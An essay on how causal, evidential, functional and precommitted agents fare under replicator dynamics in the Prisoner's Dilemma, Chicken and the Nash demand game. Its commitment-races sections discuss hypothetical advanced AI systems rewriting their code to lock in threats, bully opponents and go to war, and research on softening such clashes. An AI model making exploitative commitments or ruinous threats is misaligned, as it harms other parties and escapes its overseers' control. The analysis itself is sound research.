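# How causal, evidential and precommitted agents fare in mixed populations

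## Decision procedures as competing types in a population

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among acts when the outcome depends on chance or on what other people do. Philosophers usually compare such rules one problem at a time, by asking what each recommends and who ends up richer. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into biology in the 1970s, instead models a population in which several kinds of agent interact and those with higher payoffs leave more copies. Whether a rule succeeds can then depend on which other kinds of agent are in the population.

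In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach each other on a single-lane road. Suppose one has locked her steering wheel so that she can only go straight. If the other driver sees the lock and can still steer, he swerves to avoid a crash, so she loses nothing and he loses a little. If the other driver has also locked his wheel, they crash. The same rule gives her the best possible result in the first case and the worst in the second.

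The woman is a committed agent, which means she bound herself in advance to an act and carries it out even when breaking the commitment would leave her better off. The man yields, which means he gives way because that is his best reply. Each has a type, a decision procedure or fixed rule that an agent carries and passes on to its copies. A type's share is the fraction of the population that carries it.

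### Four kinds of agent in one Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same time, and without contact, whether to cooperate or defect. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 1 |
| Defect | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 3 more. Yet two defectors get 4 each where two cooperators would have had 7.

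A causal agent picks the act with the best expected effects, treating what others do as fixed. If it thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q, it expects 1 + 6q from cooperating and 4 + 6q from defecting, so it defects at every q. It defects even against an exact copy of itself, because the copy's choice, though unknown, is fixed and nothing the agent does can affect it. Both defect and get 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains this reasoning by distinguishing efficacy from auspiciousness. Cooperating would be a good sign that the copy cooperates, but it would not make the copy cooperate.

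An evidential agent picks the act that would be the best news, counting its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If the other player makes the same choice with probability m, cooperating has an expected payoff of 7m + (1 − m) and defecting has one of 4m + 10(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m exceeds three quarters. Against a copy, m is 1, so the agent compares 7 with 4 and cooperates. Against a stranger, when its own choice is no evidence about the stranger's, it defects, like the causal agent. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through an example with a partner who is 80% likely to choose alike, and evidential reasoning favours cooperation there too. With Topper's payoffs, cooperating would yield an expected 5.8 and defecting 5.2.

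A functional agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) named the theory, usually shortened to FDT. Writers also use the names timeless and logical decision theory (TDT, LDT) for the same family of ideas. Against a copy, a functional agent cooperates and gets 7, because the same procedure produces both choices, so both players cooperate or both defect. Against a causal agent, it defects, because the other player runs a different procedure and the functional agent's choice doesn't affect what that player does.

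Unlike in the cases so far, evidential and functional agents choose differently when a correlation comes from something other than shared reasoning. In Topper's example, a gene makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is evidence of having the gene, so an evidential agent abstains; on Topper's numbers, it scores smoking at −60 and abstaining at −26. The causal and functional agents both smoke, because neither the act nor the procedure behind it affects whether they have the gene.

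MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reduce the three theories to three operations. The evidential agent conditions on its act, as if it had learned what it would do. The causal agent intervenes on the act, setting it independently of its causes. The functional agent intervenes on the rule that produces the act. This last operation requires a way to tell which decisions depend on the same procedure, and Topper considers the theory's biggest open problem to be that no method exists for learning this from raw data. A population model avoids the problem because the modeller stipulates which agents are copies of each other.

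Unlike the other three types, a precommitted agent follows a fixed rule instead of reasoning at the moment of choice, and its payoff depends on that rule. An agent bound to cooperate with everybody gets 7 from a copy and 1 from a defecting stranger. An agent bound to cooperate only with others under the same bond gets 7 and 4, as a functional agent would.

Yudkowsky and Soares show why an agent might want to bind itself in advance. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once safe in the city, a causal or an evidential agent sees nothing to gain by paying. The driver foresees this and leaves him there. Either agent would have signed a binding promise beforehand. A functional agent pays without having signed anything, because it acts as it would have committed itself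 to act. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in its favour, since commitments take foresight and sometimes money.

### From acts to types

The Prisoner's Dilemma table has acts for its rows. A population model needs a table whose rows are types, because what an agent hands on to its copies is a procedure, and one procedure may cooperate with this opponent and defect on the next. To fill a cell, the modeller sets two procedures against each other, works out what each will do, and reads the payoff from the original game. For causal agents, functional agents and agents committed to unconditional cooperation, all of whom recognise each other, the result is this (payoffs to the row type):

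| | against causal | against functional | against committed cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Functional | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Committed cooperator | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The functional agent earns 10 from the committed cooperator because the cooperator's act does not depend on the functional agent's decision procedure. The modeller could add a row for an evidential agent, but would first have to decide how strongly its choices correlate with those of each other type.

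More generally, the decision theories are not always enough to fill in the table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal agent has one best act whatever it believes. But many games have several equilibria, or pairs of acts in which each is the best reply to the other, and in those games choosing the best reply does not settle what two causal agents will do.

Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes traders who divide a gain of 4. A bold trader takes 3 from a cautious one and leaves 1, two cautious traders split evenly, and two bold traders reach no deal and get nothing. Each trader therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. If two causal traders meet and each tosses a coin to choose between boldness and caution, they average 1.5. If they follow a convention that the owner of the shop is bold and the visitor cautious, they average 2 over many meetings. Both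 patterns are equilibria. Mailath reviews the usual explanations of how players come to expect the same one (they talk beforehand, one solution is obvious, or they learn from experience) and finds learning the least problematic, but each explanation assumes more than maximisation. The payoff a model assigns to causal agents who meet each other is therefore partly the modeller's choice.

The modeller must also specify whether agents can see each other's types. Locking the steering wheel will not make the other driver swerve if that driver cannot see the lock, and copies that cannot recognise each other cannot cooperate only with copies. Topper makes it common knowledge who is a twin, which is a strong assumption for humans. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it is less strange for AI systems, because other agents can duplicate or inspect their source code or model weights. If types are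 hidden, the entries in the table may no longer be fixed, because the best act against an unrecognised opponent depends on how common each type is.

### Which type grows

Given a payoff table, the standard rule for how the types' shares change is replicator dynamics, under which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, interpret this rule in two ways. Either successful agents have more offspring, or less successful agents imitate them. The basic version assumes a very large population in which anyone may meet anyone.

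Take two types, A and B, and write a for what A earns against A, b for A against B, c for B against A and d for B against B. If A has share x, an A agent earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and a B agent earns cx + d(1 − x). The population average weights these by x and 1 − x, so A's lead over the average is (1 − x) times its lead over B, and the rule becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

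A's share grows when the square bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. When A is very rare, nearly everyone meets B and the bracket is close to b − d, so A can invade, meaning grow from a very small share, if b is greater than d. When B is very rare, the bracket is close to a − c, so B can invade if c is greater than a. The bracket changes linearly with A's share, so it crosses zero at most once.

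If b > d and a > c, A invades B, B cannot invade A, and A takes over, with its share going to one. For causal agents (A) among committed cooperators (B), a = 4, b = 10, c = 1 and d = 7, so the equation reduces to dx/dt = 3x(1 − x). The causal agents spread from any starting share above zero. As their share rises from zero to one, the average payoff, 7 − 3x, falls from 7 to 4.

If b > d and c > a, each type can invade the other, and the population settles into a stable mixture, which biologists call a polymorphism. Setting the bracket to zero gives A's share there:

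x* = (b − d) / ((b − d) + (c − a)).

If A is Mailath's bold trader and B the cautious one, then a = 0, b = 3, c = 1 and d = 2, and the stable share of bold traders is x* = 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If the bold share rises to 60%, bold traders earn 1.2 and cautious ones 1.4, so the share falls back. Now suppose causal agents replace the cautious traders. They yield to a visibly bold opponent, and when they meet each other, each tosses a coin to decide whether to be bold. This lowers d to 1.5 and raises the stable share of bold traders to 60%, so the modeller's assumption about how yielding agents treat each other changes the result by ten percentage points.

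If a > c and d > b, neither type can invade the other. The same formula now gives a threshold share, above which the first type takes over and below which the second does. Mailath's example is a team in which high effort gives a payoff of 5 if the others also make it and 0 if they do not, while low effort gives 3 regardless. Here x* = (0 − 3)/((0 − 3) + (3 − 5)) = 3/5. High effort spreads to everyone if more than 60% start with it, and low effort does if fewer than 60% do, so two populations with the same types and rules can end up in opposite states because their starting shares differ.

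A type can take over even when some of the payoffs are equal, but it may spread slowly at first. In the table of types above, functional agents among causal ones have a = 7 and b = c = d = 4. They never earn less than causal agents and earn more when they meet each other, so they take over, and the equation becomes dx/dt = 3x²(1 − x). At a share of 1%, they grow a hundred times more slowly than causal agents would among committed cooperators, because they have almost nobody to cooperate with.

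### Cycles and drift

Two types cannot cycle under these dynamics in continuous time. The state of the population is a single number, x, and at each value of x the equation gives one direction of travel. To come back to a share it had left, the population would have to pass through some intermediate share once going up and once going down. (Where generations arrive in jumps, some updating rules let the share leap over its resting point and back.)

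With three types, the state is a point in a triangle, so the population can cycle. Let the types be rock, paper and scissors, with shares r, p and s, and score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Rock earns s − p, paper earns r − s and scissors earn p − r. The population average is zero because each win is matched by a loss, so each type's payoff is also its proportional growth rate. These rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s stays constant and the population cycles forever around a closed loop. If it starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, paper gains first, then scissors, then rock.

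If a win adds more to a type's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product of the three shares rises and the shares spiral in to one third each. If a loss subtracts more, they spiral outwards until one type or another is close to vanishing. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (2008) studies the game in finite populations, where random births and deaths can wipe out a type when its share is low, and derives a critical population size above which all three types probably persist.

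When all types earn the same, their shares stay constant under the replicator equation, but in a finite population they change by chance, which is called neutral drift. Traulsen and Hauert show that a single agent of a new type that earns the same as the others has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over a population of N. Drift can also bring a population to a point where payoffs differ again. In a case from Mailath's analysis of bargaining, small disturbances move the population along a line of rest points until it reaches one from which it moves far away.

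### Earning more, and earning more than one's rivals

A decision theory specifies how an agent can maximize its own payoff, but under replicator dynamics, changes in a type's share depend only on the difference between its payoff and the others'. In the two-type equation, the four payoffs appear only as a − c and b − d. If everyone earns 5 more from meeting an A agent, a and c both rise by 5 and the shares evolve as before. A benefit that a type provides therefore doesn't help it grow unless the benefit reaches its own kind more often than it reaches rivals.

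When types are hidden, functional agents can earn more by cooperating and still lose share to causal agents. Suppose the two types meet at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and cannot tell each other apart, with functional agents making up a share x of the population. A functional agent must choose one act for all opponents, and it knows that other functional agents will choose the same. Cooperating earns it 7x + (1 − x), or 1 + 6x, while defecting earns 4, so it cooperates when functional agents make up more than half the population. The causal agents always defect and then earn 10x + 4(1 − x), or 4 + 6x. At a functional share of three quarters, cooperation raises the functional agents' payoff from 4 to 5.5 and the causal agents' from 4 to 8.5, so selection reduces the functional share. When that share falls to one half, functional agents stop cooperating and everyone earns 4. Selection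 then favours neither type, and their shares drift. If drift takes the functional share back above one half, cooperation resumes and selection pushes it down again.

The same type, with its reasoning unchanged, took over the population when opponents could recognise it. Theorems about when agents who always give the best reply survive selection must account for this difference between absolute and relative payoff.

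### Whether winning shows rationality

The type that spreads may not be the rational one. Philosophers were arguing about a similar question, whether higher payoffs show that a choice is rational, long before anyone ran decision theories against each other in a population. Their usual case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would also take an open box holding $1,000. Evidential and functional agents take one box. Causal agents take both, since the contents are already settled. Topper calculates that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of yourself has the same structure, with the copy in the predictor's place.

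Yudkowsky and Soares take the difference in wealth as the main reason to prefer their theory. They argue that if functional agents reliably get more of what they want, it would be strange for some other theory to be the correct account of rationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes the inference more carefully by comparing decision theories to medicines under test. If the test varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, but if it varies the whole decision theory, the theories that recommend one box make people rich. On Greene's account, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary, and a table that compares types of agent varies the theory.

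Defenders of causal decision theory accept the figures but reject the inference. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He did not expect this to persuade his opponents, because no one can construct the reverse case, in which a predictor enriches people who choose irrationally by evidential standards. Once she announced this plan, that choice would become good news, and so rational by those standards. Lewis called the result a standoff. The dispute is still open, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years without a consensus. Neal defends two-boxing in realistic cases and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

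Other critics ask whether the agents who end up rich and those who end up poor faced the same choice. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known causal theorists choose from a five-star menu and known evidential theorists choose between rotten meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this doesn't show that their theory is more rational. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer for Newcomb's problem. The predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide, so anyone can qualify for the million by predictably taking one box. The same answer applies to the locked steering wheel, since the other driver yields to the act she foresees.

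How well a type does still depends on the other types in the population. Bold traders earn more than cautious ones when they make up less than half the population, and less when they make up more than half. Anyone who judges a disposition's rationality by its success must therefore say that the rational disposition changes at the halfway mark. Someone who judges dispositions by what they earn in their surroundings can accept that, but then a type's success supports it only relative to a particular mixture.

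Success can be measured in different ways. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) objects that authors often declare one theory better than another without defining good performance, and proposes asking how agents would fare if a policy enforced one theory across the whole population. This standard is clear, but it measures each type only among its own kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committed cooperators would score 7 by this standard and causal agents 4, yet causal agents take over a population of committed cooperators.

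Selection may also change agents' preferences instead of their decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that causal agents with different preferences could achieve the same results. One who cares about a twin as much as about herself will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse a blackmailer. The payoffs above support the twin example. An agent who values the other's payoff equally sees 14 from mutual cooperation against 11 from exploiting a cooperator, and 11 from cooperating against 8 from defecting when the other defects, so she always prefers to cooperate. But selection depends on what she actually earns. If her concern extends to every opponent, she collects 1 from each selfish defector, and the selfish type displaces her as it displaces any committed cooperator.

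## Chicken: committed drivers among drivers who yield

How many drivers with locked steering wheels can a population support? To answer that, the game of Chicken needs payoffs:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2 | 0 |
| Go straight | 4 | −2 |

Biologists call this game Hawk-Dove. The payoffs match a fight over a prize worth 4. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury worth −8.

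Suppose there are two types of driver, committed and causal. Committed drivers always go straight, and everybody can see that their wheels are locked. A causal driver who meets one would get 0 for swerving and −2 for crashing, so he swerves. When two causal drivers meet, each one's best act depends on what the other will do. If the other goes straight with probability p, going straight earns 4 − 6p on average and swerving earns 2 − 2p. These are equal at p = 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight half the time. They earn 1 each on average, and a quarter of their meetings end in a crash.

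The table of types is then (payoffs to the row type):

| | against committed | against causal |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | −2 | 4 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 |

A lone committed driver among causal drivers earns 4 while they earn 1. A lone causal driver among committed ones earns 0 while they earn −2. Each type can invade the other, and the replicator equation for the committed share x becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3 − 5x).

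The population settles into a stable mixture at x = 3/5, where a committed driver earns −2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 0.4 and a causal driver earns 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Each driver in an all-causal population earns 1, so the spread of commitment leaves everyone worse off, including the committed drivers.

When a share x of the drivers are committed, the average payoff is 1 + 2x − 5x². It rises to a peak of 1.2 at 20% committed drivers and falls below 1 only when their share passes 40%. A few committed drivers raise the average because a committed driver and a causal one never crash into each other, while two causal drivers sometimes do. At the stable mixture, though, 40% of all meetings end in a crash.

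### A coin that both drivers can see

The figure of 1 for two causal drivers depends on the equilibrium they play. Suppose instead that they both watch a coin toss that decides who goes straight. Neither gains by disobeying, because the driver assigned to swerve expects the other to go straight and prefers 0 to −2, while the driver assigned to go straight expects the other to swerve and prefers 4 to 2. Over many meetings they average 2 each and never crash.

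If two causal drivers who meet each earn 2 instead of 1, the stable committed share is (4 − 2)/((4 − 2) + (0 + 2)) = 1/2, and everyone earns 1 on average. This change lowers the committed share from 60% to 50% and more than doubles everyone's average payoff, though drivers in a population with no committed drivers would each earn 2.

As long as everyone else yields to committed drivers, at least half the population ends up committed, however the yielding drivers play against each other. If each yielding driver earns v on average when two of them meet, the stable committed share is (4 − v)/(6 − v) and everyone's average payoff there is 2v/(6 − v). The share falls as v rises, but two drivers can never earn more than 4 between them, so v is at most 2, which gives a share of one half.

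### Evidential drivers

An evidential driver who recognises another, and is sure that they will choose alike, expects 2 from swerving and −2 from going straight, so he swerves. More generally, if the other driver makes the same choice with probability m, swerving has an expected payoff of 2m and going straight has one of 4 − 6m, so he swerves whenever m is above one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, cooperation required m to be above three quarters.

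When an evidential driver meets a committed driver, his choice is no evidence about hers, because he can see that her wheel is locked. He gets 0 if he yields and −2 if he doesn't, so he yields, as a causal driver would.

When an evidential driver meets a causal one, neither driver's choice is evidence about the other's, so they play ordinary Chicken, which has several equilibria. Neither theory determines which one they will play. The table below assumes that they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.

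| | against committed | against causal | against evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidential | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Evidential drivers get the same payoffs as causal drivers, except that they get 1 more when they meet each other. Their average payoff is therefore higher by an amount equal to their share of the population. At a share of 1% the lead is 0.01, so they spread slowly at first, then faster as their share grows.

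The evidential drivers completely displace the causal drivers but not the committed ones. As they take over, the committed share falls from 60% to 50% and everyone's payoff rises from 0.4 to 1. A causal driver entering the final mixture would earn 0.5, so his type could not return. The committed drivers remain because they still get 4 from everyone who yields. Replacing the evidential drivers with functional ones would change nothing here. Two functional drivers would also both swerve, and a functional driver would also yield to a committed driver, whose lock is there whatever the functional driver's decision procedure recommends.

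The outcome depends on what causal and evidential drivers expect of each other. Suppose causal drivers expect evidential ones to swerve, and evidential drivers expect causal ones to go straight. Each act is the best reply to the other, so both expectations are confirmed. Causal drivers then get 4 against evidential drivers, who get 2 against each other. Against causal drivers, other causal drivers get 1 and evidential drivers get 0. Causal drivers therefore displace the evidential ones, and the committed share returns to 60%. With the opposite expectations, the evidential drivers win, and faster than before.

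### Hiding the locked wheel

Now suppose nobody can see a lock or recognise a type before acting. Committed drivers still go straight. Causal drivers know how often drivers in general go straight and respond to that frequency.

Going straight is the best reply if the frequency of going straight is below one half, and swerving is the best reply if it is above. While the committed drivers' share of the population, x, is less than one half, the causal drivers adjust until the overall frequency is exactly one half. Each causal driver must then go straight with probability (1 − 2x)/(2(1 − x)), which is 50% when nobody is committed, 37.5% when a fifth are, and zero when half are. Committed drivers, causal drivers who go straight and causal drivers who swerve all earn 1 on average.

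Selection therefore doesn't push a committed share between 0 and 50% up or down, though in a finite population the share drifts. Above 50%, causal drivers always swerve, but so many others go straight that committed drivers do worse than causal ones. At a committed share of 75%, committed drivers get −0.5 and causal drivers 0.5, so the share falls back towards 50%. In an all-causal population, a driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 4 instead of 1, while one whose commitment is hidden still gets 1.

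If causal drivers settle their meetings with a shared coin, a hidden lock lowers a driver's payoff. A committed driver ignores the coin, but the causal driver facing her doesn't know this and follows it. Half the time he swerves and she gets 4, and half the time he goes straight and they crash. She averages 1 against causal drivers, who average 2 against each other. Committed drivers earn exactly 1 less than causal drivers at every share below one half, so selection removes them.

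But commitment can spread even if other drivers don't always notice it. Suppose the causal drivers again have no coin, and each notices a locked wheel with probability s. A rare committed driver then earns 1 + 3s while the causal drivers earn 1, so she can invade for any s above 0. The stable committed share is 3/(8 − 3s). With s = 1 this gives the earlier 60%. If drivers notice half the locked wheels, the share is about 46% and everyone earns about 0.77. If they notice a tenth, the share is still about 39%, but the average payoff rises back to 0.96.

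Evidential drivers do no better when the committed drivers' locked wheels are hidden. Suppose that the population consists of evidential and committed drivers who can't tell each other apart. An evidential driver expects other evidential drivers to do whatever he does, so if he goes straight, he expects to crash into everyone. He therefore always swerves, a committed driver gets a payoff of 4 from him without having to show her lock, and the population still settles at half committed.

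When types are hidden, causal drivers also exploit evidential drivers, much as causal agents exploited functional agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If three quarters of the population are evidential and one quarter causal, the causal drivers all go straight and earn 2.5, while the evidential drivers earn 1.5. The evidential share again falls to one half and then drifts. Evidential drivers displaced causal ones in the earlier table only because they could recognise each other.

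### The race to commit

So far, each driver has been either committed or not from the start. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) asks what happens when agents can choose to commit. He argues that "consequentialists", his term for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, are both "bullies" and "cowards". They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to credible threats, even ones made purely to exploit them.

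All the causal and evidential drivers above are cowards in this sense, since they yield to a visible lock without asking why it is there. If they had locks of their own, they would also be bullies. The first of two such drivers to commit wins, so both want to commit as early as possible. In *The Commitment Races problem*, "early" depends on what an agent has learned, not on clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, because its best reply is then to give in. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has learned much about the others, and perhaps before it has thought much about what it is committing to.

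Suppose two causal drivers decide at the same moment whether to lock their wheels, and each sees the other's wheel before steering. If both lock, they get −2 each. If only one locks, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither locks, they play the mixed equilibrium and get 1 each on average. These payoffs match the table of committed and causal types above, except that the rows now stand for choices. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver locks with probability 60% and expects 0.4, the same figures that reproduction leads to. Both drivers would be better off if locking were impossible, because each would then expect 1.

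Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems, which might commit themselves by rewriting their own code. In his example, two such systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule for dividing gains fairly. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war. One objection is that such capable systems would foresee this. He answers that they face the pressure to commit early while they are still less capable. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that people are bad at binding themselves but a program can be altered to do so, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he added in 2020 that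 he considered the problem among the most important to think about.

Reputation can slow the race to commit. A child who expects more bullying after handing over lunch money has a reason to refuse, even if refusing hurts today. Kokotajlo thinks such effects dominate in most ordinary situations, where the stakes are low. In the population models here, drivers meet strangers once and have no reputation to protect.

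### How many others can be bullied

The gain from committing depends on how many others yield. Suppose that a share y of the population yields to a locked wheel and the rest always go straight. A committed driver earns 4y − 2(1 − y), or 6y − 2, and a causal driver earns y:

| Share that yields | Committed earns | Causal earns | Gain from committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
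| 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1 |

Kokotajlo later made this dependence on the population explicit. He wrote that an agent has a very strong incentive to adopt an exploitative policy if it is confident that the others are consequentialists. If many of them have defences against exploitation, the incentive reverses, because bullying then leads to damaging fights and might even cause the others to gang up on the bully. He expects such defences to be common, because evolution or learning will usually have given agents some resistance. In his view, few agents start out as pure consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way, and those that do tend not to stay that way.

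The driving model supports part of this. If defenders go straight against a locked wheel but behave like causal drivers towards everyone else, an uncommitted driver gets 1 from each meeting, whoever the other driver is. A committed driver still gets 6y − 2, so committing is better only if more than half the population yields to a locked wheel. With enough defenders, nobody has a reason to commit.

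Defenders do worse than yielding drivers if some drivers are already committed. A defender gets −2 from each meeting with a committed driver, while a yielding driver gets 0. The two types do equally well in all other meetings, so yielding drivers gain share on defenders as long as any committed drivers remain. Yielding also survives in the plain two-type model. An all-causal population is unstable, as Kokotajlo's view implies, but 40% of the population remains causal after the committed drivers have spread as far as they can, because each driver who stops yielding makes yielding more attractive to the rest.

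### DiGiovanni's replies

A popular solution to commitment races, defended by Yudkowsky among others, is to insist on a fair division and reject unfair demands often enough that making them doesn't pay. In Chicken, a driver who went straight one time in three against a driver who had locked her wheel would cut the committed driver's expected payoff from 4 to 2, the same as she would get if both swerved. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this works only if nearly all agents adopt the same policy or the opponent chooses a policy in response to yours, and that nobody can count on either condition. The second may fail because the person who adopts the fair policy has refused to respond to the opponent's demands for fear of being exploited, and the opponent may have refused for the same reason.

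A defence deters drivers who are still deciding whether to lock their wheels, but it has no effect on those who have already locked them, and they crash into the defender. Kokotajlo accepted that a consequentialist would want such a defence only if it expected to meet few drivers who had already committed, and he did not regard the problem as solved. The two writers seem to differ over how far a defender can rely on others to adapt.

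Two "updateless" agents can still crash, although some writers hope that such agents would avoid the race. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning where it stands, so it can work out a good commitment later instead of rushing into a bad one. DiGiovanni grants that this would prevent commitments made out of sheer ignorance. But if two updateless agents both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are playing simultaneous Chicken again. With the payoffs above, each goes straight if it believes the other will do so less than half the time. If both put the chance at 40%, each expects 1.6 from going straight and 1.2 from swerving, so both go straight and crash.

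DiGiovanni doubts that selection would lead agents to bargain in the same way and so make compatible demands. He argues that bargaining problems are hard because of the other agents, so one method is more effective than another only relative to a distribution of opponents. Agents that became successful among different opponents may have learned different methods. Sharing a decision theory would not ensure compatible demands either, since two agents who accept the same theory can still model a situation differently or notice different evidence. He does expect fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents accepts them.

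He also rejects the claim that selection clearly favours evidential or functional agents over causal ones, arguing that causal agents can commit in advance to any policy that would benefit them. One commenter objected that causal agents who do this in effect become functional agents, which would show that selection favours the functional type. DiGiovanni replied that selection favours agents that benefit from how observers respond to them, but need not favour agents that act as they would have committed to act when nobody could have observed the commitment.

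The calculations with causal drivers agree with him. A lock earns its owner 3 more than her neighbours if they see it and no more than them if they don't. Evidential drivers are a partial exception, because they also yield to committed drivers whose commitment they can't see. This benefits the committed drivers and gives evidential drivers no advantage over causal ones. Their advantage came from recognising one another, which requires observable types.

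### Committing without looking, and softer crashes

The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent needn't hurry to commit, provided it doesn't look at the other side's commitment before making its own. Since neither side has then seen the other's commitment, both have a reason to choose demands that will probably be compatible.

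The essay also proposes penalties that keep a small mismatch from becoming a disaster. Suppose two sides each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own portion falls short of 51%. Each side's final share f then satisfies f = 49 − (51 − f)/2, so f is 47, three points less than an even split. Chicken as set out above has no such middle option, because a driver either swerves or doesn't.

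Refusing to look protects a driver only from opponents who would have committed because she was looking. If every causal driver wore a blindfold, the population would be in the hidden case, and drivers would gain nothing by locking their wheels. But if 60% of drivers are already committed, a blindfolded driver's best choice is to swerve, and she does no better than if she could see.

The essay's author soon found a similar gap. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to opponents who had committed before they could know about the exception. This seems sensible, since it would save the agent from some crashes without encouraging anyone to commit. But then agents who commit in ignorance do benefit, and the race may return. A commenter on the essay had already given a different reason to expect that racing won't work, which depends on how common exploiters are. If many agents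 exploit others' readiness to yield to immovable opponents, people will come to suspect that every immovable opponent started out as an exploiter, and they will stop yielding. The author conceded that this account might be better than the essay's own. In the driving model, this would turn yielding drivers into defenders as the committed share rose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, treats the problem as open in its 2026 research agenda. In its example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. The agenda looks for ways to make the clash less damaging rather than ways to make the demands compatible. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For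 instance, both sides might keep their demands but agree to abide by the result of a simulated war, instead of fighting a real one, if bargaining fails.

The agenda recognises a moral hazard, since agents who expect a milder conflict may demand more. One condition it considers is that an agent must make the same demands it would have made if the other side had declined to take part.

That condition restrains what an individual agent demands, but selection can produce the same hazard even when nobody changes their demands. When the causal drivers shared a coin, half the population was committed and everyone earned 1. If a crash gives each driver −1 instead of −2, the committed drivers' average at those shares rises to 1.5, while the causal drivers, who never crash, still average 1. The committed type therefore spreads until it reaches a new stable share of 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. Everyone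 then earns 2/3, which is less than before crashes became milder. The agenda is about particular agents striking a bargain and does not assume that they multiply according to payoff. Where they do, the severity of the crash limits the committed share, and reducing it leaves the whole population worse off.

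## Dividing ten: fixed demands, yielding agents and refusers

A driver in Chicken can commit to going straight, but a bargainer can choose how much to demand. In the Nash demand game, two agents each name a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what she named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of numbers that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, because either agent would get less by lowering her number alone and nothing by raising it.

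*Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* (2019) is a mock folk tale that Zack M. Davis wrote from an argument by Jessica Taylor. It follows a large population whose members meet at random, play this game and leave descendants according to payoff. At first everyone is a causal agent, and when two causal agents meet, each names 5. Then some agents who always name 9 arrive. A causal agent who recognises a 9-demander takes the 9 as fixed and names 1, since 1 is better than nothing. Two 9-demanders who meet get nothing.

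| | against 9-demander | against causal |
|---|---|---|
| 9-demander | 0 | 9 |
| Causal | 1 | 5 |

If causal agents have a share c, a 9-demander earns 9c on average and a causal agent earns 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c. The replicator equation is then

dc/dt = c(1 − c)(1 − 5c).

The population settles at one fifth causal agents and four fifths 9-demanders, and everyone earns 1.8 on average, down from 5. The whole loss comes from meetings between two 9-demanders, which make up 64% of all meetings and leave both agents with nothing. In the other 36%, the agents divide the full 10, an average of 5 each, so the overall average is 36% of 5, or 1.8. A few committed drivers raised the average payoff in Chicken, but 9-demanders can only lower it here, because two causal agents already divide the whole 10.

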